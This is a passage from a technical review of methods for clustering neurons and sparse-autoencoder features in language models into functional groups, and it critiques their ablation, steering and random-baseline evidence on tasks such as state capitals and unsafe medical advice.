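In an invented example, a Dallas neuron has input attributions to "capital", "state" and "Dallas" of (0, 0.1, 0.9), and a Texas neuron has (0, 0.3, 0.8). Their contributions to "Austin" and "Texas" are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), respectively. The similarities are 0.97 for inputs and 0.98 for outputs, with a harmonic mean of about 0.97. The method would almost certainly group these neurons together, even though they belong to successive steps.

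Adding prompts about Houston wouldn't lower this score. The Texas neuron should appear on those prompts without the Dallas neuron, so they wouldn't be included in the average. They could still help indirectly, by linking the Texas neuron to Houston neurons that have no link to Dallas.

One of the 64 clusters is labeled "Dallas Texas" and may be a merger of this kind, but we can't tell from the label whether the cluster contains both human supernodes. A language model wrote each label from descriptions of what activates the cluster and what it promotes, so "Dallas Texas" could mean that the cluster responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Texas".

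### How good are the clusters on ADAG's own measures?

*ADAG* scores clusters on three properties: similar roles within a cluster, even sizes, and few pairs of neurons with opposite effects. The table shows some of the alternatives at k = 64 on the capitals data. "Average" means the ordinary average of the two similarities, with negative values set to zero. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean.

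| Method | Silhouette | Opposing pairs | Size variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| Average, normalised | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Average, unnormalised | 0.27 | 5.2% | 2.04 |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | −0.18 | 22.5% | 7.12 |

The researchers chose the first method, which is reasonable if the aim is a readable graph with clusters they can steer. With 16 clusters, it has a silhouette score of only 0.07 and 0.1% opposing pairs. The third method has the best silhouette score, but its clusters are very uneven and more of them mix opposite effects.

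Even 0.19 is low for a score that can reach 1. Many neurons are nearly as close to another cluster as to their own, so the boundaries are probably blurred. The score is also a poor independent test because it uses the same profiles as the clustering. The count of opposing pairs has a similar problem, since the harmonic mean gives a similarity of zero to any pair with opposite effects. The count is also lenient, because it includes a pair only if the two neurons have opposite effects on every candidate answer. Two neurons with opposite effects on four of five answers aren't counted.

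The bottom two rows are more informative. K-means and spectral clustering on the joined profiles used the same information but did much worse, so how the method combines similarities clearly matters.

### What happened when the researchers ablated the clusters?

For the Dallas prompt, *ADAG* lists results for 25 clusters, each ablated separately by setting its neurons to zero. Without ablation, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. For 22 of the clusters, ablation changed that probability by less than 3 percentage points. Many of those clusters concern other states, so we wouldn't expect them to matter.

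Two clusters had large effects when ablated. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Ablating the "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

These two results fit the two-step account well, because the model failed in a different way each time. Without the first cluster, it still tended to name a capital but was less certain of the state (assuming that "Oklahoma" was the start of "Oklahoma City"). Without the second, it gave the right state instead of its capital. The second result also held for other prompts. On the question about California, ablating the same cluster changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California", at 87.1%. On the question about Georgia, it raised "Georgia" to 96.5%, but "Georgia" seems to be more likely than "Atlanta" on that prompt anyway, since most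 other ablations left it at around 60% to 70%.

The clusters for individual states are less convincing outside Texas. Ablating the "Los Angeles California" cluster reduced the probability of "Sacramento" only to 89.1%, compared with 93% to 95% after most other ablations. Ablating "Georgia Savannah" reduced the probability of "Atlanta" from about a third to 5.5%, which fits the cluster's label, but "Georgia" rose to 75.8%. If this cluster supplied the name of the state, "Georgia" should have become less likely. The model may store this information in several places, or the clustering may have divided the relevant neurons among several groups.

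The labels aren't very stable either. The cluster called "Los Angeles California" in the ablation results is called "state tokens" in a separate list of descriptions.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger model. The model answered "Austin" with nearly 100% probability, and 14 of the 16 clusters listed had almost no effect when ablated. Ablating "Austin Dallas capital" reduced "Austin" to 2.6%, and the most likely next token became "O", which might begin "Oklahoma City" or "Olympia". Ablating "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" to 1.0%, although the label suggests that this cluster would matter for Sacramento and not for Austin. This result supports the paper's description of the cluster as a broad group for capitals.

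For addition, the clusters look sensible but have weak effects. One is active when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. On 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the top answer from 42. Removing the cluster "correct even operand sums" had a small but specific effect, raising the probabilities of 41 and 43 from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%. This is what we'd expect if several groups of neurons each narrow down the answer and the others can compensate when one is missing. Weak effects from ablating one cluster at a time therefore don't rule out a real role.

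### Unsafe medical advice

The other main experiment uses a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking pills without checking what they are. *ADAG* traced the circuits for this prompt and about 150 variants, then grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. For each cluster, it set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, generated 50 answers, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the advice was unsafe.

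| Cluster label | Neurons | Unsafe when set to zero | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Without steering, 28% of the answers were unsafe. Earlier work on the same prompt reported 5.5% with a different judge, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Comparisons within the table are more reliable because they use the same judge.

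The first two clusters have the largest effects, although each contains few neurons. Removing the first or doubling the second raised the unsafe rate to about 90%. The opposite changes had smaller effects, and the drop from 28% to 20% after doubling the first could be due to chance. Across variants of the prompt, unsafe answers tended to be less common when the first cluster had more influence (correlation −0.70) and more common when the second did (0.71).

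The third cluster seems essential for unsafe answers, since none occurred when it was ablated. But the researchers attribute its effect to general instruction-following. If they are right, ablating the cluster prevents unsafe answers by making the model less likely to do what the user asks, which would affect many harmless requests too. A cluster can therefore have a large and coherent effect on one prompt even if its function is much more general.

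The fourth cluster's effect contradicts its label. If the cluster deflected the model towards safety, removing it should have produced more unsafe answers, but it produced none. Removing "Unsafe pill advice framing" should have lowered the unsafe rate, but doubled it. The labels come from descriptions of what activates a cluster and which next tokens it promotes, and the next token may be a poor predictor of whether the whole answer is safe.

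The correlations across prompt variants also don't reliably indicate causes. The strongest, 0.74, was for the "advice safety refusal" cluster, but the unsafe rate was 46% without that cluster and 42% with it doubled, so steering it didn't move the rate in a clear direction.

The unsafe rate rose in 30 of the 40 experiments, and for 10 of the 20 clusters it rose both when the neurons were removed and when they were doubled. With 50 answers per experiment, the standard error is around 6 percentage points, so some of these increases could be chance. But almost any disturbance seems to make unsafe answers to this prompt more likely, so a rise from 28% to 40% is weak evidence that a cluster has anything to do with safety. The changes to 88% and 90% are much too large to dismiss in this way.

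### Two missing comparisons

*ADAG* does not report ablating random groups of neurons in its main text or appendices. The clusters that had little effect on the Dallas prompt are a partial substitute, since they show that removing an arbitrary cluster usually leaves the answer unchanged. However, those clusters probably contributed less to the answer already. A better control for "Dallas Texas" would be a random group with the same number of neurons in the same layers and a similar total contribution to "Austin". On the medical prompt, where most disturbances raised the unsafe rate, disturbing random groups would show how much of a rise to expect.

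The paper also doesn't measure whether its clusters agree with the eight human supernodes. Instead, it uses those supernodes to compare human and automatic descriptions. A human expert and a language model each described the supernodes, and another language model used each description to predict the supernodes' profiles. For inputs, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.779 with the human descriptions and 0.774 with the automatic ones. For outputs, it was 0.648 and 0.812, respectively.

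This suggests that automatic descriptions can be as good as an expert's once the groups exist. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring of its 20 attempts at each description, using the same score as the comparison. It also does not test whether spectral clustering would find the groups. A direct test would be to count how many of the neuron pairs that people put in the same supernode also share a cluster.

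### Grouping features by how they respond to new prompts

Birardi forms supernodes from cross-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B without a standard clustering algorithm. A language model lists the concepts likely to matter for a prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes a few short probe prompts about them. The method records where each feature fires on the probes and applies rules in a fixed order:

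1. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of cases is a detector for that word.
2. A feature in layer 7 or later that consistently peaks on words like "is" or "the" is a "say X" feature, where X is usually the content word that follows.
3. A feature that is active across much of a sentence represents a relationship.
4. Most of the remaining features represent broader concepts.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and the method leaves out features that behave inconsistently. The rules distinguish a feature that detects "Texas" from one that prepares the model to say "Austin", a distinction ADAG's profiles can blur. But the rules depend on English grammar. The English version produced no valid groups on a French prompt until Birardi added French probes and function words.

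In the first version of the study, these groups were behaviourally more coherent than groups based on geometric similarity, though the geometric groups could be more compact. Features in a group peaked on the same token in 42.5% of cases, compared with 18.3% for the geometric groups, and the similarity of their activation patterns was 0.762, compared with 0.130. The higher same-token figure is not surprising, because the rules group features by where they peak.

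A revised version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, replaces the geometric comparison with a causal test. For instance, it suppresses the Texas supernodes, amplifies the California ones and checks whether the model answers "Sacramento". On 2,450 pairs of US states, this worked 31.4% of the time with all three types of group (city, state and capital) and one fixed strength. Selecting the best combination of groups and searching for a better strength raised the rate to 72.8%. Amplifying the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence, worked only 4.2% of the time.

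Random features matched for number and layer also rarely worked. The reported success rates are 4.6% for single attempts and 0.7% for the best of several. These can't both be right if the scoring was the same, but both are far below the rates for the labelled groups. The labelled groups did much worse on paintings, where they seldom redirected the model to the right painter.

For the US states, the random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of cases, against 92.8% for the labelled groups. For books, products and paintings, they removed it more often than the labelled groups did. Birardi concludes that suppressing an answer is easy but steering to a specific new one is hard.

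This is a reason for caution about ADAG's result for "Dallas Texas", since a fall in "Austin" could come from general disruption. However, ADAG set a cluster's neurons to zero, while the swaps reversed features and strongly amplified others at the same time, which is much more disruptive. The shift from "Austin" towards other state capitals is also more specific than a loss of the answer.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

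A language model can also form supernodes by reading descriptions of the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares supernodes made this way with those in 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In one of its tests, a language model sees a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the only one that comes from that supernode. The automatic supernodes were as interpretable as the human ones, or slightly more so. Having the model refine its first grouping reduced the number of supernodes and slightly improved the scores.

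The test measures whether a group's descriptions share a recognisable theme, and a model that groups features by description would use the same criterion. A person may have a good reason to include a feature that doesn't fit the theme. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put a "synergy" feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode. That feature would be hard to pick out from its description, so it would lower the group's score even if it plays the same role as the other members on that prompt. Groups that score slightly higher than human ones could therefore match the computation less well.

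Descriptions can still help separate steps that ADAG's profiles can't. A language model could tell "mentions of Dallas" from "mentions of Texas" even when the two steps have nearly the same causes and effects.

### Grouping features by where they fire

Decoder directions in different layers aren't directly comparable, so *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each SAE feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by its activation. For each token, the method joins the model's hidden states from all layers into one long vector, which puts features from different layers in the same space.

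The distance between two features is then the smallest cost of turning one weighted set of tokens into the other. Suppose feature A has 70% of its weight on a "Dallas" token and 30% on a "Houston" token, feature B has 40% and 60% on the same tokens, and moving all the weight from one token to the other has a cost of 1. Turning A into B means moving 30% of the weight, so their distance is 0.3. If feature C fires only on a "Paris" token, and moving all the weight there from either of the other tokens has a cost of 3, then C is at a distance of 3 from both A and B. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its distances, which is useful because typical activation sizes differ between layers.

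To form supernodes, Cao and colleagues try to minimise the average distance within each group, summed over groups. Taken literally, this objective can favour the wrong groups. For example, if there are ten groups of three features, with a distance of 0.2 within groups and 0.9 between them, the correct partition gives a total of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Leaving nine features on their own and putting the other 21 together gives a total below 0.9, if a single feature counts as zero. The researchers say that standard clustering methods can be used with the table of distances, so in practice the groups also depend on the method and its settings.

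They present their groups for the Dallas prompt beside a manual version and describe the two as similar. This is encouraging, particularly because the method needs neither labels nor descriptions. However, the distance depends only on where features fire, not on how they affect the output. Two features that fire on the same tokens with the same relative strengths have a distance of zero even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. ADAG's harmonic mean was designed to separate such pairs.

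### Are human supernodes a fair standard?

The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B offers a rare comparison of human and automatic feature groups in the same intervention. In a revised study, Birardi posed the question for each of the other 49 states and tried to change the model's answer to "Austin". The automatic groups, made by probe prompting, succeeded for 40 states, and the human groups for 38. Intervening on the 100 most influential features without labels succeeded for 6. No attempt succeeded when the human labels were shuffled among the same 22 features, so it mattered which features had which label.

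The human-made groups contain 22 features in total, and the automatic groups contain 458. Each attempt amplified an average of 4 features from the human-made groups or about 97 from the automatic ones. Even if all 22 human-chosen features were among the 458, the two sets would share less than 5% of their combined members. The automatic groups changed the answer about as often as the human-made ones, although they would score poorly on simple overlap. The test only partly compares the two methods, because the automatic groups supplied the features to suppress in both cases.

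How people group features into supernodes also depends on the prompt they have in mind. Birardi found 29 features that appear in the graphs for both Dallas and Oakland but change supernode between them, and 15 of these move from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". These features might be better described as promoting state capitals in general, but a researcher who sees only the Dallas prompt has no reason to choose that broader label. ADAG averages over many prompts, so its clusters could differ from the human supernodes on one prompt without being wrong.

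Human-made groups are therefore a poor standard for judging clusters, but some of the distinctions people make, such as separating Dallas from Texas, do affect the model's output. In the swaps between states, changing only the state and capital groups succeeded in 43.6% of cases at the fixed strength. Changing the city groups as well reduced this to 31.5%, and changing the city groups alone succeeded in 8.3%. These are groups of transcoder features in Gemma, so the figures may not carry over to neurons in Llama. But they suggest that a cluster combining Dallas with Texas would work less well for changing the answer than a cluster for Texas alone, even if Dallas and Texas look similar in their causes and effects.

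## What do ablation and steering show about a cluster?

When a swap between states succeeded, the model gave an answer the researcher had predicted from the groups' labels. Results like this are the most direct evidence that a group of features has a causal role, but they don't show that the group's members work together. In the invented Texas cluster, one feature produced the whole effect.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu, Gilberti, Storks et al., ACL 2026) reports a wide range of ablation and steering experiments. The paper groups features by connected components instead of spectral clustering, so its success rates may not carry over to spectral clusters. Both methods raise the same question of what a successful intervention proves.

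### Finding the groups

Deng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that combine a concept with a relation. In "The capital city of China is", the concept is China and the relation is the capital. Each prompt began with three solved examples, and there were three tasks:

- the capital, currency and main language of 10 countries
- the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words
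- the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter of 8 English verbs

The model could do all three tasks perfectly. For each prompt, the researchers took the five most active SAE features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and treated each connected component of the remaining graph as a group.

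A correlation above 0.9 is much easier to reach on one short prompt than over a corpus. If two features each fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each fires. Features in different layers can also be linked because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, so information in one layer usually remains in the next. A group might therefore consist largely of one piece of information that the SAE in each layer detects again. This seems plausible for the country groups, since 8 of the 10 begin in the first layer and some run through nearly all 26.

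On most prompts, only two or three groups had a large effect when ablated. The researchers then had to decide by hand which group stood for which concept or relation. Automatic feature descriptions were little help. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features whose descriptions were about Scotland.

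For the country facts, they instead ablated groups and looked at what the model predicted. It normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the group they chose for China, its top predictions were "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%), so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the group they chose for the capital relation, its top predictions were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at 12% or less.

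This approach failed for translation and verbs, so in those two cases the researchers merged several influential groups to represent each concept or relation. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts. For verbs, they used a separate group for each prompt because that gave the best steering results.

The researchers therefore chose groups partly for their effects, so a large effect from ablating one of them is expected. Steering was a fairer test because the researchers used new prompts with different wording and predicted a specific answer. The amount of manual choice still matters for applying the method to a whole dictionary. Deng and colleagues think a simple rule could replace the manual choices, but they haven't tested one.

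### How often did steering work?

To steer from China to Nigeria, the researchers set the China group's features to zero and raised each feature in the Nigeria group by a fraction of its maximum activation. The model should then answer "English" when the prompt asks for the main language of China. They could also change the relation in the same way, or change the country and the relation together.

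| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts are impressive because the targets are specific. General disruption would almost never make a model answer "Abuja" to a question about China's currency. The larger Gemma 2 9B had similar success rates on the same task, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

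The averages for verbs combine relations with very different success rates. Steering towards the first letter worked 81% of the time and towards the capitalised form 31% of the time, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. When relation steering failed on verbs, the output was usually nonsense. Some groups may also have had the wrong label. When the researchers steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, so they suggest the group may represent words beginning with "s".

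The researchers tried 20 steering strengths and reported the best one, using the same experiments to choose the strength and to measure success. Changing the country succeeded 87% of the time at 5% of the maximum activation, 96% at 10% and 84% at 15%, but only 22% at 25%. Picking the best strength therefore inflated the result a little, and changing the country works only within a narrow range of strengths. Changing the relation was less sensitive to strength, succeeding at least 83% of the time at every strength from 35% to 60% of the maximum.

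#### Did ablation leave other tasks alone?

Deng and colleagues also ablated the groups for one task and measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks. When they tested the model on the task whose groups they had ablated, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated concept and relation.

| Groups ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
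| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for country facts look highly specific because ablating them has little effect on other tasks, but the researchers' selection of features makes this result likely. Every feature in these groups fires on at most 1% of tokens, so most are probably inactive on unrelated questions, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A random set of equally rare features might affect the other tasks just as little. The verb groups are not specific even by this lenient test, since ablating them lowers the model's accuracy on country facts by about a quarter.

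#### Why did transcoders do worse?

The method worked much less well with transcoder features. Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders for the same model, lowering the correlation threshold to 0.7 and skipping the filter for common features. This produced large, overlapping groups, so they kept only the features unique to each language. They found groups with a causal effect for only 7 of the 11 words. After they tuned the steering strength, changing the language worked about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAE features.

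On some prompts, researchers could ablate nearly all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Another likely reason is that a transcoder covers only one MLP's output, so ablating its features leaves the attention blocks' contributions intact. These SAEs cover the residual stream, which includes those contributions.

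If so, the high success rates with SAE features show that the groups capture much of the model's information about a country or language, but they are weaker evidence about which parts of the model compute with that information. The transcoder groups did contain some of the language features that Hanna and colleagues had earlier picked by hand for an intervention, so their low success rate doesn't mean that they were meaningless.

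### Why might a group steer the output?

Suppose that ablating a group of five features lowers the correct answer's logit by 3.0. One strong feature might cause almost all of the drop, or the five might make separate contributions that add up. The features might also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present. For example, any one of them might be enough on its own, or the model might need all five.

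The table gives invented numbers for each case. All of them are drops in the score.

| | Strongest feature alone | Sum of the five single effects | The other four together | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong feature | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Separate contributions | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Backups | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| All five needed | 3.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ablating the whole group gives a drop of 3.0 in every case, so it can't distinguish between them. Ablating every feature except the strongest reveals when a group depends on a single feature, because the drop is then only 0.2. We can detect interaction by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. The joint effect is far larger than the sum if the features are backups for one another, and far smaller if the model needs all five.

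Deng and colleagues made part of this comparison. For each concept and relation in the country task, they steered with only the feature that had the largest ablation effect. This worked 83% of the time for concepts (96% with the full group), 83% for relations (93%) and 75% for both together (90%). They conclude that concepts are spread across populations of features and that their steering succeeded largely because it manipulated whole groups.

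That conclusion seems too strong, because one feature achieved more than 80% of the full group's success rate in each case. The group's advantage of 10 to 15 percentage points could come from stronger total steering. The researchers tuned the strength for whole groups and don't report tuning it again for single features, some of which might have matched their groups if steered more strongly. They also didn't test the groups without their strongest features, or compare joint effects with the sums of individual effects, so we can't tell whether the remaining features interact or just add more of the same effect.

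#### Choosing what to measure

Whether two features seem to interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose ablating either of two features lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 3 to 1, and ablating both lowers it to −1. (The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong.) On this scale, the effects add up exactly. But the probability of a correct answer falls from 95% to 73% when one feature is ablated and to 27% when both are. Ablating either feature alone lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, but ablating both lowers it by 68, which looks like a strong interaction.

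Deng and colleagues ranked groups and features by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It has a similar problem because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Two equal effects that simply add up therefore give about four times the KL divergence of one. A researcher testing for interaction should use scores or log-odds instead.

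### Which random groups make a fair comparison?

Researchers compared spectral clusters with random baselines well before anyone clustered SAE features. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each neuron of an image classifier (or each channel, in convolutional networks) as a node in a graph. They linked nodes in adjacent layers by the absolute values of the weights between them, divided each network into 12 spectral clusters and calculated the normalised cut. Then they shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the procedure.

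Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on the training method. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of images placed side by side. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were easier to divide when the answer was the sum of two unrelated digits than when both images showed the same digit. This fits the idea that clusters form when parts of a network do separate jobs, but a low normalised cut doesn't show what any cluster does.

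Several of the same researchers then tested the clusters by removing them. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided smaller image classifiers into 16 spectral clusters and ImageNet models into 32, based on either weights or correlated activations. They removed each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer.

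Ablating a cluster was unusually damaging more often than chance would predict, but ablating clusters wasn't always more damaging on average than ablating random groups. Both can be true if a few clusters matter a lot and many others matter less than a typical random group. Hod and colleagues also found that neurons in a cluster responded more consistently to the same image features than neurons in random groups, but they didn't respond more consistently to the classes the network was trained to recognise.

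These results concern neurons in image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about feature clusters in language models, but the comparison with random groups is easy to reuse. Deng and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and neither does ADAG for its ablations.

#### Why size and layer are not enough

A random group of features of the same size and from the same layer is too weak a control for ablating a cluster of SAE features. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so ablating five random ones will usually do nothing. Ablating a cluster of five active features would have a clearly larger effect, even if those features were unrelated.

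A fairer control also matches the group's total attribution, the sum of its members' estimated effects on the output. In the invented group whose five features each contribute 0.6 separately, the cluster has no special effect as a group, because ablating five random features with a total attribution of 3.0 should also lower the score by about 3.0. If the five features are backups, their attributions are probably small. A matched random group would then lower the score by about 0.5, far less than the cluster's joint effect of 3.0.

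Matching features on how often or how strongly they fire would not achieve this. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four models with SAEs on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. They ablated single features and compared the results with two kinds of prediction. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from gradients had the right sign for 91% to 97%, while predictions from a linear fit between a feature's activation and the output had the right sign for only 17% to 35%, partly because many predicted no effect.

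In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard activation-based method ranked first had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates those results but isn't independent evidence for them.

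Guo and colleagues found that gradient estimates remained useful when they steered by a feature's maximum observed activation. When they steered by five times that amount, the estimates were off by more than half for most features. Random controls for strong steering should therefore use measured single-feature effects rather than gradient estimates where feasible.

When a cluster is compared with only 19 random groups, its best possible result is first out of 20. That happens 5% of the time by chance, so anyone who tests dozens of clusters should expect a few such results.

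### Do joint effects exceed the sum of single effects?

Even random features may interact to some extent, because a model's later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. A cluster therefore needs to show more interaction than comparable features usually do. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) gives an idea of how much is usual.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token. They kept a random subset of the 16, removed the others, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then measured a score for the model's behaviour, such as how much it preferred the correct verb form. They repeated this for 384 subsets, used 256 of them to fit a formula, and tested it on the other 128. The formula was

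score(S) ≈ c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ

Here S is the set of features kept, aᵢ is the separate effect of feature i, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of keeping features i and j together. The first sum is over the features in S, and the second is over pairs of features in S. Leaving out the second sum gives a purely additive model, and the share of the variation it fails to explain is a measure of interaction.

The experiments covered six behaviours in each of three models: Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Across these 18 combinations, the additive model left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variation unexplained on the median prompt, so single effects predicted joint effects very well. Adding pair terms improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms worked less well,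 so the improvement didn't come only from having more terms.

This makes it more likely that a typical cluster affects the output through separate contributions that add up, at least in the layers tested, which were mostly in the second half of the model. Interaction was greater in earlier layers. For factual prompts in Mistral, the additive model missed 27% of the variation at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24, probably partly because effects have fewer layers in which to combine after layer 24. Deng and colleagues' groups often span many layers, including early ones, so interaction could matter more for them.

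Ma and colleagues also tested whether the additive model fits SAE features better than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 16 features' contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same space. The model fitted the original features better in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it failed to explain 2.2% of the variation with SAE features and 12.0% with the mixtures. The gap was sometimes tiny, as when Mistral compared two numbers (6.5% and 6.6%). On the whole, though, SAE features behave more like separate parts than arbitrary directions do.

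#### Steering with several features

In a steering experiment, the effects of single features predicted the effects of combinations much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 features, each from a different layer, that an earlier study had selected for steering Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 combinations. The additive model did not explain 64% of the variation in accuracy between combinations, and the version with pairs still did not explain 39%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.59 without pairs and 0.78 with them.

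One likely reason for the difference is that steering at an early layer can change how the model responds to steering at a later one. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it records only whether the correct option has the highest score. Small changes in the scores may add up without affecting accuracy until the correct option gains or loses the top position. Including the pairs didn't help in every subject. For law questions, the share missed rose from 77% to 93% when the researchers included the pairs.

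These experiments don't test clusters, because Ma and colleagues didn't group the features. To test clusters with the same method, a researcher could take a prompt that activates several of them, keep and remove features at random, estimate the pair terms bᵢⱼ, and check whether these terms are larger within clusters than between them. The pairs being compared should have similar single effects and similar decoder cosines. The cosines matter because two features that push the activation in the same direction may interact just because the model's response to that direction levels off. If pairs within clusters still interacted more, the clusters would reflect something about how the model combines features.

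A group of features that don't interact could still be a computational unit. If several features each supply part of the model's information about Nigeria, their effects might just add up, and the evidence for a common role would have to come from their effects on different questions. Deng and colleagues amplified the same group of Nigeria features on 27 prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of other countries, and the model gave the correct answer for Nigeria every time. There is no reason to expect a random group matched only on its attribution to "Abuja" to produce "Naira" when the question is about currency. But a single Nigeria feature might produce both answers, so the result supports a common role for the group only if the other members can steer the model without the strongest one.

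## Do the same clusters return with another dictionary, seed or method?

In most experiments so far, each group came from a single dictionary. If a second training run finds different features, the groups may change too. It is hard to argue that the model computes with a group that exists in only one dictionary.

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of the features in large SAEs have a close match in an SAE trained from another seed. For its own dictionary of 15 features, the rate was 93.3%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports that the match rate falls as the dictionary grows, from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. At 54.5%, a cluster of ten features would have about five matches on average. If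 the features matched independently, all ten would match 0.2% of the time.

But a group could return even if its individual features don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single features, but it gives no figure for the clusters. Conversely, spectral clustering could cut the ring of six in a different place even if every feature in it returned exactly.

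### Groups that shrink as the dictionary grows

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied features that fire on the same token. They used SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and further SAEs on other layers and on Gemma-2-2b. They compared how often each pair of features fired together to p(i) × p(j), the rate expected if the two fired independently. Some pairs fired together more often than this, and many less often.

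Clarke and colleagues linked features by Jaccard similarity, which stops a feature that is active almost everywhere from having strong links to everything. But it doesn't subtract chance overlap, so two common features score higher than two rare ones even if the features in each pair fire independently of each other. The researchers then raised the cut-off for links until the largest group had at most 200 features, which makes the groups connected components rather than spectral clusters.

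Some of the groups are easy to interpret. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth, the hub, that links to the others. Viewed with the rest of the group, the hub marks days written without a space in front, though by itself it looks like a second Tuesday feature. Another group, in Gemma-2-2b, fires on the word "of" and distinguishes quantities. As the "all of" feature gets stronger relative to the "some of" feature, the text moves from phrases like "many of" to phrases like "almost all of". A third group separates uses of "how", and several of its features fire at once when the use is ambiguous.

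The hub is a good argument for studying groups, because its role is hard to see from its top examples. Other groups are missing obvious members. The group for months has no feature for May, although the dictionary contains one. A group for number words in Gemma covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues found these examples by looking through plots and didn't intervene on the groups, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

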